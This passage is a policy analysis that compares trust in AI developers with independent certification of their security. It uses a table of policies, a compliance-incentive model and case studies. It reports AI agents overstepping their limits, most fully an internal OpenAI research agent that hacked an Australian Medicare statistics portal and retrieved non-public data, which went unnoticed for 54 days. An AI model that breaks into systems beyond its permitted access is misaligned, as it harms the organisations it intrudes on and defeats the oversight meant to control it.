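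A dispute in February 2026 supports Ball's point. Within a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own policy. Like most such policies, OpenAI's has ambiguities, and no trusted institution existed to resolve them, so people argued about it on social media. Ball takes no position on who was right.

| Policy | Who sets the requirements | Who checks | What a company risks by breaking them |
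|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own framework | The company | Only people the company invites | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | The signatories, in general terms | An auditor the company hires | Bad publicity |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company, on topics the law lists | Nobody routinely | Legal action by the state |
| Illinois's audit law | The company, on topics the law lists | An auditor the company hires, every year from 2028 | Legal action and an unfavourable published report |
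| Certification | A standards body or scheme owner | Accredited reviewers and a certification body | Loss of the certificate |

### The best case for trust

Trust-based policy is quick. The signatories of the Accord have about three months to hire auditors, whereas Illinois's audit law gives developers almost 18 months. Trust-based policy also adapts easily. If someone publishes a new way to hide instructions in email, a developer can change its tests within the same week, while a certification scheme may need months to consult laboratories and vendors.

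Developers also know more about their systems than anyone else. Ball doubts that officials could currently write standards that improve on what the laboratories already do, and thinks trying would probably make security worse. He also expects advanced AI to change what standards can achieve and what they should require. In early 2026 he therefore called trusting the laboratories "the best option on the table", but insisted that the trust shouldn't be blind. He expected the time for independent verification to come within a year or two.

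Ball advises AVERI without pay, is affiliated with Fathom and owns a small share of AIUC, all of which promote or sell outside review. His reluctance to impose standards immediately therefore runs against his interests, if anything. But he wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that attack makes a long wait harder to defend.

Another argument for trust is that companies may be more open with people who won't punish them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that documents its product's weaknesses shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where they are. A competitor that discloses little avoids this risk. For example, a patient who sued the maker of the hospital's agent could use the maker's test results against it, but only if its engineers had run the tests. A regulator that promised to keep such findings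 confidential might therefore learn about more weaknesses than one that treated every finding as evidence for a fine.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues use the same observation to argue for certification, because unverified disclosures earn a company little trust. The two conclusions are compatible, since a government could protect companies that report weaknesses promptly and still have someone check that the reports are complete.

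### The record of trust

Voluntary commitments have a mixed record. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic broke no law and made the change in a published policy. But a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, which is when the new policy no longer requires one.

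OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia shows how long a government can remain uninformed when it depends on a company's report. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses documents from the Australian parliament, gives a timeline:

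| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of its agents' runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency responsible for Medicare noticed the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 92 |

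The government said the agent hadn't accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach and had reported it in an unacceptable way, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He promised to report future breaches immediately and said OpenAI would support laws requiring such reports, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

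A legal duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI recording the breach and sending its email. It wouldn't have helped with the 54 days before that, when OpenAI needed better monitoring, or with the nine days the news took to travel through the Australian government. Certifying OpenAI's public products wouldn't have helped either, because this was an internal agent without the safeguards those products usually have. An audit of the whole company might have found that nobody was watching such agents closely enough.

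Trust also did some good in this case. OpenAI found the breach itself and told the government which vulnerability the agent had used, while Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach. Albanese then said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. That may be justified, but it gives other companies a reason not to search as hard for their own breaches.

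Companies have kept other promises that no law enforced. OpenAI published its safety policy voluntarily for more than two years before SB 53 obliged it to follow one. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns, MercoPress reports, and a month later Anthropic gave METR's team access like an employee's. The public record may look worse than the companies' conduct because kept promises rarely make the news, or better because outsiders can't count promises broken in secret.

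Boeing's 737 MAX is a common example in arguments against self-regulation. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its safety oversight to Boeing, whose employees acted as the regulator's representatives. According to Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*, two crashes killed 346 people, and Boeing had withheld critical information about its flight-control software from regulators and pilots. Forum AI, which has an interest because it evaluates AI models, concludes that AI needs independent certification. But the 737 MAX was certified, so the case is also a warning about certification by reviewers who work for the company they are reviewing.

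The US defence department used to rely on contractors to attest to their own cybersecurity, but is now introducing outside assessments for many of those that handle sensitive information. This suggests that the department no longer considers a contractor's word sufficient, though the change alone doesn't prove that assessed contractors are harder to attack. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that created these regimes similarly believed that market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate safeguards.

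### The argument for certification

The case for certification depends on four premises:

1. Outsiders can't judge a product's security for themselves.
2. Developers can gain by doing less than they claim.
3. Independent experts can find out whether a security claim is true.
4. Their findings change what developers do.

If outsiders can't judge security, careful developers may lose business to careless ones. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims. Suppose a secure email agent is worth $100,000 to a hospital and an insecure one $20,000, and half the agents on sale are secure. A hospital that can't tell them apart would pay at most about $60,000. If a secure agent costs $70,000 to build and run, its maker will leave the market, leaving only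 insecure ones. A reliable certificate that added $10,000 to the cost would let the secure agent sell at a profit.

One objection is that buyers can learn from experience, news of breaches and their own tests. This works for failures that are frequent and visible, such as an agent that often sends replies to the wrong patient, but works badly for the theft of model weights, which even the developer may not notice.

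Even developers of ordinary honesty can gain by doing less than they claim. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that a company that can't tell whether its rivals are taking precautions will tend to take fewer itself, for fear of falling behind. It can be more cautious once it knows that the others are being careful too. Reliable verification would therefore help companies that want to behave well.

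A policy has to work even for the least careful company. Large developers have reputations to protect, and OpenAI gave up a release when no law required it to, but companies differ in how much they care about their reputations. The same company may also behave differently when it is short of money or behind a rival.

Experts can check some claims much better than others. Certification has a clear advantage over trust for claims about permissions, access and company practice. Its advantage is smaller for claims about a model's behaviour, because tests can disprove these claims but not prove them, and the developer may be better placed to judge them.

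### When compliance pays

The premise that reviews change what developers do is easier to assess with a simple model. Let S be what a developer saves by ignoring a requirement, q the chance that someone reviews it, d the chance that a review detects and reports the violation, and L the loss if that happens. A developer that cares only about money complies when

S < q × d × L

Suppose a developer could save $3 million a year by not monitoring who has access to its model weights. This number and the others below are invented.

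| Policy | q | d | L | Expected loss | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, with an occasional investigation | 10% | 50% | $20 million | $1 million | No |
| Certification with thorough reviews | 100% | 50% | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Certification with weak tests | 100% | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | No |
| Certification with a lenient reviewer, who finds half the violations but reports a quarter of those | 100% | 12.5% | $20 million | $2.5 million | No |
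| Thorough reviews with a small fine | 100% | 50% | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Thorough reviews of a random quarter of developers, with a larger penalty | 25% | 50% | $40 million | $5 million | Yes |

Certification raises q from 10% to 100%, but in this example the developer complies only if reviews expose more than 15% of violations. Otherwise, it can keep ignoring the requirement and probably still get the certificate. The public might then be worse off than under a policy of trust, since buyers would pay for the reviews and be less cautious because of them. Compulsory pollution audits in Gujarat had much the same problem before researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid.

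In the model, trust can also be enough on its own. With a 5% overall chance of exposure, the developer would comply without certification if exposure would cost it more than $60 million. A large developer could lose that much from customers leaving after a scandal. Trust therefore works best for companies with valuable reputations and for violations that tend to be discovered.

Certification can use random reviews and a larger penalty instead of a full review of every company every year. In the last row of the table, this is enough and takes perhaps a quarter of the reviewers' time. However, a small company may not be able to pay a $40 million penalty, and a court may refuse to impose one for a minor violation.

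The model assumes that developers know they are breaking a requirement and calculate whether they would benefit, but many don't know. OpenAI apparently needed 54 days to discover what its agent had done in Australia, and no penalty could have persuaded it to report a breach it hadn't noticed. For mistakes like this, a review can help even if L is zero, because it can reveal a problem that the company probably wants to fix.

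### What certification could make worse

Certification does move some trust from developers to reviewers, as its critics object, but a buyer who relies on both is safer than one who relies on the developer alone, provided that the two don't make the same mistakes. If the developer misses a flaw 20% of the time and an independent reviewer also misses it 20% of the time, both will miss it only 4% of the time. A reviewer who merely reads the developer's test results will miss whatever the developer missed, so both will still miss the flaw close to 20% of the time. The benefit therefore depends on reviewers who gather their own evidence and don't need to please the developer.

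Certificates can also create false confidence. Suppose a hospital uses an uncertified agent that would leak a record in 3% of years, but staff check its outgoing messages and prevent two-thirds of these leaks, which leaves 1%. The hospital then buys a certified agent that would leak in only 1% of years, and stops checking the messages. Its patients are no safer than before, despite the better product. Certificates that state their assumptions prominently would reduce this danger.

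Trust-based policy has the same problem, and less evidence supports the confidence it creates. The day after the Accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a post reproduced by The Western Journal that it "should give people more confidence" in AI companies' technology. Nobody had yet audited anything under the Accord.

Certification costs burden small firms more than large ones. A $200,000 review takes 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $2 million a year, but only 0.02% for one that earns $1 billion. Ball warns that expensive verification could keep new companies out of the field, and that verifiers might join established companies in lobbying for rules that discourage new entrants. Desai wants requirements to match the risk so that smaller developers can afford them. Accounting audits are cheap by comparison, averaging less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue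 according to a rough figure that Ball got with the help of an AI tool.

A small firm can also gain more from a certificate than a large firm can. Under a policy based on trust, well-known companies have the advantage, because a hospital may buy from a company whose name it recognises but has no such reason to trust a start-up with 12 employees. If the start-up can afford a certificate, it can compete by giving the hospital evidence that its product is secure.

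The objection that certification freezes standards is harder to answer. Once a scheme publishes its requirements, companies have a reason to meet them and stop there, even if attackers have changed their methods. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe this as a risk that the regulatory floor becomes a ceiling. An outdated requirement can also prevent improvement, such as when a company must keep an old filter because the standard names it. Schemes can reduce the problem by specifying results instead of methods and by changing the test attacks often, as AIUC-1 tries to do with its quarterly tests. But each change makes results from different years harder to compare, and vendors have to keep preparing for new requirements.

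### Combining trust and certification

Governments can use different approaches for different products. Mitch and colleagues compare four, from strict regulation to self-regulation:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
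| Voluntary certification that industry runs | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgements based on case studies, interviews and earlier research, not measurements of how often each approach prevented attacks. They also leave out one advantage the researchers see in industry-run certification, which is that developers may follow rules more sincerely if they helped to write them. The researchers' choice of approach depends partly on how much harm AI could do, and they think government enforcement and strict standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe.

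The same reasoning applies to ordinary products. Suppose a yearly review costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a serious breach from 3% to 1%. The review would prevent an average of $4 million of harm a year if a breach would cause $200 million of harm, but only $200,000 if a breach would cause $10 million, so it is worth the money only in the first case. A government could therefore accept developers' own assessments for low-risk products, as CERT-In does, and require outside review for agents that handle patient records or for facilities that hold valuable weights.

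Another combination is for developers to make their own promises and outsiders to verify them. Ball proposes private verification bodies, under federal oversight, that would check whether frontier developers live up to their public claims about safety and security. These bodies could start without a new law if insurers required verification for coverage. This approach would keep the flexibility of trust while making false claims riskier. On its own, it would have the same weakness as the Illinois law, under which a company can do well by promising little. A regulator could set a minimum, such as SL3 for the weights of the most capable models, and let companies promise more.

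Governments could also treat incident reporting separately from certification. A company that reported a breach within 72 hours could receive a lower penalty or none, while one that hid a breach could lose its certificate. This would preserve some of the openness that supporters of trust-based policy care about. Brundage suggests rewarding people who report false claims, as the US securities regulator does for financial fraud. He also suggests that regulators require all companies to share certain information, so that no company puts itself at a disadvantage by sharing first.

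The Accord could develop in this direction. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and they acknowledge in the text that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law as the technology evolves. They could start with Desai's recommendations, which include minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and clear statements of what each assessment left out. But it would be better if a public body or an independent standards organisation made the final decisions, because otherwise the companies would be writing the rules for their own auditors. Crowell & Moring also warn that the companies' meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

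Papakonstantinou and colleagues see certification as a complement to regulation and to companies' internal controls. The hospital's agent needs all three. Only the maker's engineers can watch the product every day and repair it within hours. Independent reviewers can tell the hospital whether the agent performed as claimed when they tested it. Neither group can force a careless competitor to submit to a review, compensate a patient whose records leak, or decide how much risk patients should have to accept. Legislatures and courts have to do that, and they can do it better with evidence from independent reviewers.
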